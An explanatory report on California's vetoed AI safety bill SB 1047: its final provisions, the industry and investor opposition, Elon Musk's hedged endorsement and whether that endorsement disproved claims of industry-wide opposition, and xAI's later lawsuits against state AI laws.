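# Elon Musk's support for California's SB 1047 and the claim that the tech industry opposed the bill

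## What would SB 1047 have required, and who in the tech industry opposed it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. Most of the technology companies and investors that took a public position on SB 1047 opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, posted in support of the bill on 26 August, and some supporters cited his post in response to the claim that the whole industry opposed it.

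How much Musk's post could prove depends on what the bill would have required and who opposed it. Both are easy to get wrong because lawmakers amended the text ten times between March and August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a copy of the official bill history. Many news reports describe a version that was outdated by the final votes.

### The final text

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom applied to "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. From 2027, a state body called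 the Government Operations Agency could have changed the two computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it would use, and when it would order a shutdown. It also had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could have requested the full version.

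SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. It is based on what a sensible person in the developer's position would have done, so a developer could meet it even if harm followed. The bill listed several factors for courts to treat as "relevant but not conclusive", including the quality of the developer's protocol and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model.

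Critical harm had four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- conduct by a model acting with limited human oversight that would be a serious crime if a human did it, and that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
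- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The $500 million figure applied only to the cyberattacks and the autonomous crimes, though press summaries often apply it to the whole bill. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The shutdown requirement, widely known as the "kill switch", would have applied only to training runs and to models and copies under the developer's control. It would not have covered copies running on other people's computers, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

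From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and have a senior officer sign a yearly statement of compliance. The bill did not create a licence or require official approval before a model's release.

Employees could have told the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner if they believed that their company was breaking these rules or that one of its models posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the company could not have stopped them or retaliated. The same protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and warnings about models below the size threshold.

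The attorney general would have enforced the safety duties and could have sued for damages and court orders. A violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, could also have brought civil penalties. These were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold.

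### What changed in August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August on condition that it be amended, and the amendments were added to the text on 19 and 22 August. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called them significant. Wiener dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and left a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. He also removed the penalty of perjury, which could have made a false statement to the state a crime. Developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, which critics read as close to a guarantee, and instead had to take "reasonable care". The $10 million floor for fine-tuning was also new, and it meant that small companies that adapt large models no longer counted as developers.

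Wiener also narrowed the attorney general's powers. The final text still allowed court orders against any violation, and penalties where a threat was imminent, contrary to some reports that the state could sue only after a disaster.

The amendments did not win over the organised opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of trade associations sent legislators CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) on 23 August, the day after the last changes. They acknowledged that the amendments had dealt with perjury and the timing of training, but argued that "the vast majority of the bill's core concerns" remained.

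The bill passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records that it passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 on 28 August. The next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9. (Some press reports give other totals.) The softer version drew more votes against it in the Senate than the stricter one had. This may be because federal politicians and several large companies had spoken out between the two Senate votes, though the roll call doesn't record reasons.

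### The opponents and their reasons

Business groups criticized the bill early and remained its most thorough critics. In April, CalChamber (2024) called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible" and asked for federal rules instead. The August alert added detailed objections, which vary considerably in quality when compared with the bill's final text.

The weakest objection concerned the scope of critical harm. CalChamber complained that the definition included automated phishing campaigns, but it included them only if the phishing amounted to an attack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage, or did harm on a similar scale. The alert also quotes a requirement that cloud companies predict whether a customer would "deploy" a covered model, but the final text uses "train".

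The objection about liability was more serious. CalChamber argued that developers would answer for whatever strangers built on their models, as if an engine maker had to guarantee every car its engine might later be put in. But the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and it excluded harms that the developer's own creation or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Read literally, it counted fine-tuned copies as derivatives only if the tuning had cost more than $10 million. A developer could still be held responsible for harm from a cheaper modification if the original model had materially enabled it, and the protocol had to address modifications by others. CalChamber also asked whether it is ever reasonable to release a model if the developer cannot rule out that a third party will someday misuse it. The bill did not settle this, so a court would have had to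 decide, and until one did, a cautious company lawyer might well have advised against release.

CalChamber also objected to the bill's threshold because computing power and cost are only a rough guide to danger. A cheap, efficient model could do critical harm without being covered. This objection holds however the bill is read, but it is an argument for a different and possibly broader bill. That is in some tension with the complaint that SB 1047 covered too much.

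OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, came out against the bill on 21 August. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but objected to a state, rather than the federal government, regulating it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that weapons risks are national security matters for federal agencies, that states competing for scarce experts would dilute expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He accepted that states could still legislate on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is mostly accurate, though Kwon did name the safety protocols and the new board as matters for the federal government,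 without arguing that either was unworkable. His warning about departures is also incomplete, because the bill would have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its offices.

Other large companies objected with different force:

- Meta had the most particular grievance, since it gives away the weights of its Llama models. It warned Wiener that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI.
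- Google also sent Wiener a letter of concerns, and it belonged to trade associations that opposed the bill outright.
- Microsoft proposed substantial amendments. To count it simply as an opponent, as some lists do, loses that difference.

Among investors, Y Combinator, which funds and trains young startups, organised a letter from founders against an earlier version of the bill in June. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill through the summer, arguing that its thresholds were arbitrary and could shift, and that startups would bear the burden. Few startups spend $100 million on training one model or $10 million on fine-tuning one, so the direct burden would have been small. The indirect burden is harder to dismiss, because many startups build on open-weight models that others paid to train. If Meta had stopped releasing such models for fear of liability,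 those startups would have lost a free input even if the law didn't cover them.

Open-source developers shared that fear. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, wrote in opposition to the bill. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who co-founded Creative Commons, disagreed. He expected the bill to make open models safer and therefore more attractive to the developers who use them. The two sides made opposite predictions about how Meta's lawyers would interpret "reasonable care", and neither prediction was tested because the bill was vetoed.

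After the final vote the U.S. Chamber of Commerce joined those urging Newsom to veto the bill.

### The companies and employees who did not oppose it

Anthropic, the developer of Claude and a direct competitor of OpenAI, is the hardest company to classify as a supporter or opponent. It had asked for substantial changes over the summer and got several of them. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new version was "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs". He added that "we are not certain of this" and that some aspects still seemed "concerning or ambiguous".

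Some accounts report this as support for the bill and others do not. Amodei told the governor that the bill would probably do more good than harm, but he also expressed some doubt. That makes it hard to call Anthropic an opponent, though whether it was a supporter depends on how much conviction the word requires. Saying that Anthropic endorsed SB 1047 overstates its position, while saying that the leading AI companies opposed the bill overlooks it.

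Smaller companies also supported the bill. A blog explainer, *What is California's SB-1047?* (2024), lists "a host of tech companies" among the supporters, along with labour organisations and the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce. This source is thin and doesn't give the companies' sizes or their share of the industry. If it is right about the Los Angeles chamber, organised business in California was divided over the bill.

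In June, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, opened with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies about the dangers of the technology. The statement took no position on the bill. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI called on Newsom in a letter to sign the bill. They were a small fraction of those companies' staff, and some had already left, so the letter does not show what most employees thought. It does show that not everyone who had built OpenAI's models shared the company's official position.

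### "Most of the industry" and "all of it"

People often cited the claim that the tech industry as a whole opposed SB 1047 as a reason to think the bill was harmful. They reasoned that if everyone who understands the technology opposes a law, the law is probably bad.

The claim appears in print mostly as shorthand. Gillmore (2024), in *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate*, wrote that the bill "has been hotly contested by the tech industry", though the story opens by noting dozens of stakeholders on both sides. McKay, in *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*, described a debate "between lawmakers and the tech industry". CalChamber, an opponent, came close to the claim when it said the bill does "precisely what the business community has warned against". None of them wrote that every company opposed the bill, but their phrasing gives that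 impression.

More careful writers claimed only that many in the tech industry opposed the bill. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported opposition from "many major tech companies, startups and venture capitalists", and OpenAI said that it was joining "other AI labs", which doesn't imply that every lab agreed. This narrower claim is well supported, since most of the companies, investors and trade groups that spoke publicly, including some of the largest, were against the bill. But nobody surveyed the industry, and many technology companies never took a position. The claim that the industry as a whole opposed the bill was already doubtful on 21 August, five days before Musk's post, because of what Amodei had written.

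The bill also faced the opposite charge, that the large AI companies secretly wanted it. This would be regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving established companies at the expense of competitors and the public. The bill would supposedly create a regulatory moat, a compliance cost that established companies can afford but newcomers cannot. Some critics said that SB 1047 would concentrate power in the biggest developers in this way.

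OpenAI opposed the bill, and Meta and Google objected to it, which fits badly with the charge of regulatory capture. But companies can publicly oppose a rule they expect to profit from, so the text of the bill is better evidence. A company that spent less than $100 million on training a model, and less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered one, would not have needed an audit or a protocol. The bill could therefore have hindered only challengers with more than $10 million to spend on a single model. An audit would have cost little compared with training a frontier model, but it would have been a heavier burden for a company that fine-tuned a covered model for a little over $10 million. The bill could more plausibly have led to capture through its effect on open-weight models. If liability had discouraged their release, companies that sell access to closed models would have faced less free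 competition, yet OpenAI, one of those companies, opposed the bill.

The two charges also undercut each other. A critic can't consistently cite OpenAI's opposition as proof that the bill was harmful and also call that opposition a pretence, though a critic could say that startups hated the bill and giants quietly liked it. xAI fit neither group neatly, because it was founded only in 2023 but had the money to train models above the bill's threshold, where it would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

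## What did Elon Musk say about the bill, and what did he stand to lose or gain?

Musk posted his view of SB 1047 on X, the social network he owns, on 26 August 2024. The Assembly passed the bill two days later, in the last week of the legislative session. Wiener had made his final amendments on 22 August, so Musk was commenting on the version that went to Newsom, though neither of his posts shows how closely he had read it.

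### The two posts

Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* printed both sentences of Musk's first post. He wrote that this was "a tough call and will make some people upset" but that, "all things considered", California "should probably pass" the bill. He conceded that there was a case against it but didn't say what it was or what had outweighed it. He was about as confident as Amodei, though Amodei had also told Newsom what still worried him about the text.

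Musk gave his only reason in the second sentence. He wrote that he had advocated AI regulation "for over 20 years", and he compared AI with other regulated products and technologies that might endanger the public. This is a reason to regulate AI, but not necessarily through SB 1047. A new drug needs official approval before it can be sold, while the makers of many everyday goods are mainly held liable in court after harm occurs. SB 1047 fell between the two, imposing duties before release but requiring no licence. The comparison also doesn't settle whether a state or the federal government should write the rules, the question behind OpenAI's main objection.

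Musk did not comment on any particular provision, such as the shutdown requirement or the audits, or on the bill's effect on open-weight models. Readers therefore can't tell from his post whether he had weighed the objections of Meta and CalChamber or had simply decided that some regulation was better than none.

Musk mentioned xAI only in a follow-up, quoted in Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024). In it, he repeated that his position was consistent with 20 years of his own statements and added, "The xAI team is primarily in Palo Alto, so this affects us too." He also called backing the bill a "bitter pill".

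Musk was right that the bill would affect xAI, but the Palo Alto office was not the legal reason. The bill's coverage did not depend on where a developer had its offices, so xAI could not have escaped it by moving its staff to another state. According to *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California’s AI bill* (2024), a news report from the day of the post, the company would have been subject to the bill "despite his pledge to leave California".

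GovTech's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters* reported that San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, sent a letter opposing the bill on the same Monday that Musk posted. Breed wanted more consultation and feared "unnecessary bureaucracy". By the end of the week, when the bill was on its way to Newsom, KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, named Musk among the bill's "high-profile supporters". Summaries of this kind tended to leave out his "probably".

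### What xAI stood to lose

The bill regulated models rather than companies, so whether it affected xAI depended on whether the company would train a model above the thresholds, which it very probably would have. xAI had raised $6 billion in May 2024, and the bill's $100 million cost threshold is less than 2 percent of that. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that xAI had also just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, and judged that the law would "likely" affect Musk personally.

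The protocols, audits and incident reports would have required money and staff time from xAI, but the fines look small relative to its funds. If xAI had judged a model too risky to release under the bill, it would have had to hold the model back, and a delay of a few months might have hurt more than a fine because xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI. xAI also had more work left to do than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already published safety frameworks in 2023.

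Besides xAI, the bill might also have affected Tesla, Musk's car company. SB 1047 made no exception for carmakers, so Tesla would have had the same duties if it had trained a large enough model. In April 2024 Musk had told investors that it was a mistake to value Tesla as just a car company, and he was presenting it as an AI and robotics business. He did not mention Tesla in either post.

### Rivals, an adviser and a quarrel

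Musk had also co-founded OpenAI, the bill's best-known opponent among AI developers, in December 2015. He later fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had sued the company twice by August 2024, as Hetzner recounts. His support for a law that a competitor and legal opponent wanted to stop invites suspicion about his motives, but the final text did not single out OpenAI. Musk could have gained on his rival only if the rules had slowed OpenAI more than they slowed xAI. Because xAI started later, the rules were at least as likely to slow xAI more.

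xAI also had a link to the bill's backers. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, advised Musk on safety at xAI and directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that he had founded. The center's political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was one of three co-sponsors of SB 1047. (In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help develop it and campaign for it, while the legislator who carries it is its author.) The blog Astral Codex Ten describes both of Hendrycks's roles. It also reports that he gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics of his lobbying called it a conflict of interest.

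Musk therefore employed one of the bill's best-informed advocates, so he is more likely to have heard the case for it in detail. That doesn't mean Hendrycks persuaded him. Musk didn't mention Hendrycks in either post, and he had been warning about AI for years before he founded xAI.

Musk seems unlikely to have supported the bill out of political friendship with Wiener. The two had clashed publicly over California legislation on whether schools tell parents about a change in a child's gender identity. That conflict may have been part of why Musk found it hard to support the bill, though he did not say so.

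### Twenty years of consistency

Musk said he had advocated regulation for "over 20 years", which would mean he started before August 2004. The dated record supports about half of that. In October 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". That week, Kedmey (2014) reported in *Time* that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework.

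His words in 2014 were more tentative. CSER, a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, quoted him as "increasingly inclined" to favour "some regulatory oversight", perhaps by national governments and international bodies. That does not sound like someone who had already been advocating regulation for ten years, though he may have said similar things earlier in private or in remarks that drew less attention. The record does establish that his support for AI regulation was a decade old when he posted, and that it predated xAI, OpenAI and SB 1047.

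Musk's conduct in 2023 is harder to interpret, because he called for a six-month pause in AI development and then started an AI company, xAI. Both acts are consistent with supporting regulation, since a person can want a rule that binds every developer and still compete while no such rule exists. SB 1047 would have bound xAI along with its rivals. Founding xAI does weaken any inference that Musk would hold back voluntarily. He also had much less to lose by supporting regulation in 2014 than in 2024, when he had an AI company.

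### Musk's view and xAI's position

There is no record of a formal xAI position on SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) compares how leading AI companies have responded to proposed laws, and its only entry for xAI on this bill is that Musk "publicly supported the bill in an X post". It records that OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind opposed the bill as companies. The institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risk from AI, had supported SB 1047, so it had good reason to record an endorsement from xAI if it knew of one.

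Musk, the owner of a frontier AI company, supported SB 1047, but the evidence doesn't show that the company, xAI, endorsed it. He ran xAI and wrote that the bill "affects us", and nobody there was likely to contradict him. Still, his posts did not commit xAI to anything or show what its lawyers and engineers thought of the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic set out their views in letters to Wiener and Newsom, where officials could examine the reasoning and hold the companies to it.

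The same distinction applies to what xAI has done since. The company filed the lawsuits, so they are indirect evidence of what Musk himself thinks about regulation.

### xAI and state AI laws after SB 1047

The Future of Life Institute listed "no public stance" for xAI on SB 53, the narrower successor to SB 1047 that Newsom signed in September 2025. It listed the same for xAI on New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill, and on proposals that federal law should override state AI laws. The institute found no public stance on SB 53 from OpenAI or Meta either. The California State Assembly's committee analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic as the frontier developer in support.

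When SB 53 was about to take effect, xAI accepted it, at least on paper. In the safety framework it updated on 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) states that the document "complies with" the Act. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047 did, so the statement suggests the earlier bill would have covered xAI's models too. Complying with such a law requires a company to follow its framework as well as publish one. Around the time Newsom signed SB 53, The Information, a technology news site, reported that xAI had broken its own safety policy.

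The day before it updated the framework, xAI sued California over a different law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of the data they train on. Newsom signed that law the day before he vetoed SB 1047. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

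The company made three constitutional arguments:

- The law compels xAI to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and discriminates by viewpoint.
- Forced disclosure destroys trade secrets, which are a form of property, so the state is taking property without paying for it.
- The law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose.

The property argument has some legal support. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, noted in a commentary on the case that the Supreme Court has recognised trade secrets as property for this purpose. It added that AB 2013 also covers models released before it passed, whose makers could not have known they would have to disclose anything. But the claim fails if a high-level summary reveals no trade secrets, and xAI has not yet persuaded a court that such a summary would reveal any. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the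 case proceeds, criticising the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Much there depends on how strictly the judges test a law that compels disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, wants "strict scrutiny", which few disclosure laws would survive. The lower court used an intermediate test, and California argues for a looser one. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* describes a brief that the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed in July 2026 on the opposite side from xAI. The court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according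 to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

Training data and catastrophic risk are separate subjects, so a person could consistently want safety tests and object to publishing data sources. But xAI's First Amendment argument applies to more than training data. Lawyers who spoke to Transformer feared that a sweeping win for xAI could also undo the transparency requirements in SB 53, although they thought such a win unlikely. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish safety protocols and audit reports, so the same argument could have threatened those requirements in a bill Musk supported.

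xAI sued two other states in 2026. In Colorado it challenged a law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unequal treatment of people by automated systems. The Justice Department moved to join on xAI's side, alleging that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In April a judge paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the department and Colorado's own attorney general, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), and put off the deadline for compliance to January 2027. The timing does not establish that the lawsuit caused the repeal. Nor does the case say much about Musk's view of SB 1047, which had nothing to do with discrimination.

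The Minnesota case is harder to reconcile with the reason Musk gave in 2024. The state banned AI "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted too much lawful speech. On 4 September, a judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge also found the balance of interests heavily in the state's favour. xAI appealed the same day.

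xAI objected to the breadth of the ban, and a company can accept that a product needs regulating but still think a particular law is badly drafted. Even so, a tool that makes fake nude pictures of real people is plainly a "potential risk to the public" in the ordinary sense of Musk's words. If his principle is compatible with suing to block a ban on such a tool, we can tell little from the principle alone about which AI laws he or his company would accept.

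## Did Musk's support disprove the claim that the industry opposed the bill?

Musk's post disproved the claim that everyone in the tech industry opposed SB 1047, but not the claim that most of the industry did. Most supporters who cited the post also treated it as evidence about the bill itself. How strong that evidence is depends on why he wrote it.

### How supporters used the post

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that, of all the endorsements, Musk's had excited him most. Opponents in Silicon Valley had presented the bill as the work of "nanny-state Democrats trying to crush progress". Musk did not fit that description, as he builds rockets, often complains about regulators and had endorsed Donald Trump in July. Alexander's use of Musk's post is sound for a limited point, because one famous technology enthusiast is enough to show that a person can favour both rapid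 progress and this bill.

Other supporters read the wording as a sign of honesty. Musk usually states his political opinions without reservation, but here he admitted that the choice was hard and would annoy people. Hendrycks, his safety adviser, praised him publicly. After the veto, the bill's sponsors listed Musk among the people who had spoken well of it.

Press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office on the last two floor votes don't mention Musk. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* both cite Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and Wiener cited them again after the veto. He may still have mentioned Musk in an interview or a post, so the releases don't prove that he avoided the endorsement. Wiener may simply have thought a Democratic governor would listen more to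 scientists than to a Trump supporter with an AI company.

Wiener made the same kind of argument about a different company. When an interviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, asked him why the innovators themselves objected, he answered that one developer had promised in writing to support the bill if he amended it. He almost certainly meant Anthropic. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, published in Obsolete, that no other major AI company took that position.

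### An exception to "all"

Musk owned an AI company that the bill would very probably have covered, and he said California should probably pass it, so not everyone in the industry opposed it. This is true even if he backed the bill purely to hurt OpenAI. If only formal company positions count, Musk's support is not a counterexample, because xAI never took one. But Anthropic's letter and the startups that the sponsors listed as supporters, such as Notion and Imbue, would still be evidence against the claim.

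Careful opponents of the bill had allowed for exceptions. The policy analyst Dean Ball described a "chorus of opposition from virtually all concerned parties" in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, but he also acknowledged that a few academics and "an even smaller handful of startups" supported the bill. Musk was one more exception, though a prominent one.

Musk's post is stronger evidence against a claim about the biggest developers than against one about the whole industry, because there were so few big developers. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in a letter of 2 August that the bill had drawn concern from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem". Anthropic was still asking for changes then, so the statement was defensible. By the end of August, Anthropic had judged the bill probably beneficial and Musk, who owned xAI, wanted it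 passed. With two exceptions among perhaps half a dozen companies, "nearly every" was no longer accurate for developers, though it was still fair for investors. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, conceded that "basically the entire VC industry" was against the bill.

The claim is weaker still if "the industry" includes the people who work in it. Alexander cites a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25, with strong support among tech workers. Most of those workers don't build frontier models, and many probably hadn't heard of the bill before the poll. Still, pollsters chose the respondents, who didn't volunteer their views as the companies on the usual lists did. That makes the poll better evidence of opinion across the industry than any one owner's post.

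Opponents could still cite the industry's view as a sign that the bill was harmful, since that argument is nearly as strong when most of the industry opposes a bill as when all of it does. Supporters therefore needed a reason to give Musk's opinion more weight than the opinions of the companies that opposed the bill.

### A statement against interest

They found one in what the bill might cost him. A statement against interest is one that appears to cost the speaker something, and listeners often give it more credence for that reason. Applied to Musk, the argument has six steps:

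1. SB 1047 would have imposed costs on xAI.
2. Musk ran xAI, so he would have known this.
3. People seldom back a rule that will cost them money unless they think it is worth having.
4. So Musk sincerely thought the bill was worth having.
5. The owner of an AI company can judge whether such a company could comply.
6. So the bill was workable.

It is reasonable to infer that Musk was sincere if the bill would have hurt xAI more than it helped. It is much less reasonable to infer from his sincerity that the bill was workable. He discussed none of its provisions, and he could have been right about xAI, which had billions of dollars, but wrong about a company with far less. He also thought only that the bill should "probably" pass, and this hedging counts in favour of his honesty but limits the weight of his testimony.

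Evidence that xAI could have complied with SB 1047 does not address the objection that the bill was unnecessary. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball granted that if the dangers were established, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways" of reducing them. But he argued that they were not established, and that policy should respond to known facts. Bindu Reddy, the chief executive of the AI company Abacus.AI, made a similar objection in reply to Musk, calling the bill premature.

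### Did Musk want a moat?

Ari Paul, an investor who founded BlockTower Capital, rejected the first step. In a reply to Musk that Binance (2024) reprinted, he wrote that Musk had finished his data centre and now wanted "a regulatory moat so you can extract rents without facing competition". Reddy read Musk's post the other way and asked why he would hurt xAI's prospects. Both opposed the bill, but they disagreed about whether it would help or harm Musk's company.

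Paul was right about the timing, since xAI had just opened its Memphis cluster, but a finished data centre would not have exempted xAI from the bill's duties. Under the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer's duties began before it started training a covered model, regardless of who owned the computers or when they were built. The cluster made xAI more likely to train such a model, and so more likely to bear the costs of compliance.

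The bill also could have protected established companies only if it kept competitors out. Andreessen Horowitz argued that it would keep out startups, because several that the firm had funded had raised well over $100 million to train models. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of training one model, and a company can raise that much without spending it on a single training run. Startups that did spend it would have had the same duties as xAI. Compliance would have been a greater financial burden for them than for Google, but they could have afforded a lawyer.

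The firm's forecast that the thresholds would soon cover many startups is less persuasive. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model. Developers had trained these three from scratch, so the threshold for them was 10^26. The firm also noted that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, and that old export controls on "supercomputers" would now apply to a smartphone. Unlike those controls, SB 1047 also had a price test, and its dollar figure rose only with inflation. If the price of computing halved, a training run that had cost $120 million would cost $60 million and fall outside the bill.

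Seth Finkelstein, a programmer who commented on Aaronson's post, suggested a subtler way the bill could protect large companies from competition. A small company might have to pay lawyers and expert witnesses to prove that the bill did not cover it. The bill reduced this risk by letting developers make their own reasonable assessment of the cost at average cloud prices. A company that spent $95 million might still have needed the lawyers, but one that spent $5 million would have had little to prove.

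For companies that the bill did cover, Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* called the costs of compliance "trivial" compared with the cost of computing, even under an earlier and stricter version. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers. Although CalCompute was only a plan, it would be an odd provision in a law meant to protect companies that already had their own computing power.

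The argument that the bill would protect large companies from competition is much stronger for open-weight models, which Meta might have stopped releasing. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that the bill "might protect the Big Tech". The AI Alliance also predicted more reliance on proprietary systems, and Einar Vollset, an investor, warned in a reply to Musk that the bill could stop open-source models.

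The final text did not fully address them. It limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled, but it also required developers to take reasonable care over "derivatives". These included copies that other people had combined with new software or modified by means other than fine-tuning, whatever the changes cost. Nick Moran, another commenter on Aaronson's post, argued that no developer could test for all such changes and that the bill "effectively outlaws releasing the weights of a covered model".

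That goes too far, because reasonable care doesn't require a developer to test every possible modification, and the bill excluded harms to which the original model had not materially contributed. But Aaronson conceded part of the point in his own answer. He imagined a model that could help someone start a pandemic, with safeguards that a stranger could remove in a day. If liability stopped a company from publishing its weights, he wrote, that was "the intended effect". So supporters and opponents could agree that the bill would keep some open models off the market, but they disagreed about how many and whether those models should be released.

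xAI could have gained if liability under the bill had led Meta to stop giving away a rival product, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have gained too, and they had more customers. xAI had also published the weights of its Grok-1 model in March 2024, so the same liability might have limited its later releases. The effect on open models is a good reason to worry about the bill, but a poor explanation of why Musk in particular supported it.

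### Rivalry, hypocrisy and state power

Some opponents thought that Musk wanted to hurt his rivals, above all OpenAI. This differs from the moat charge because a person can accept harm to himself to hurt an enemy. It also fits better with OpenAI's opposition to the bill. But the bill was at least as likely to slow xAI as OpenAI. Spite may still have been his reason, and if it was, his post is no evidence of whether the bill was workable.

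Others accused him of hypocrisy, since he warned about AI while building it. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* suggested that his motives might be complicated, because he had called for a pause while his own AI projects continued, "often with fewer safeguards than rivals". This damages Musk's moral authority, but it does less to weaken the argument from interest and may even strengthen it. If xAI had fewer safeguards than its competitors, it would have had to add more to comply, and the bill would have cost it more.

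Musk was also more consistent on regulation than some of his peers. He had asked for rules and then accepted a set that applied to him. Fortune (2024) noted in July that the bill's opponents included companies and AI leaders who had earlier asked for rules. Those opponents could reasonably want some rules and still reject these.

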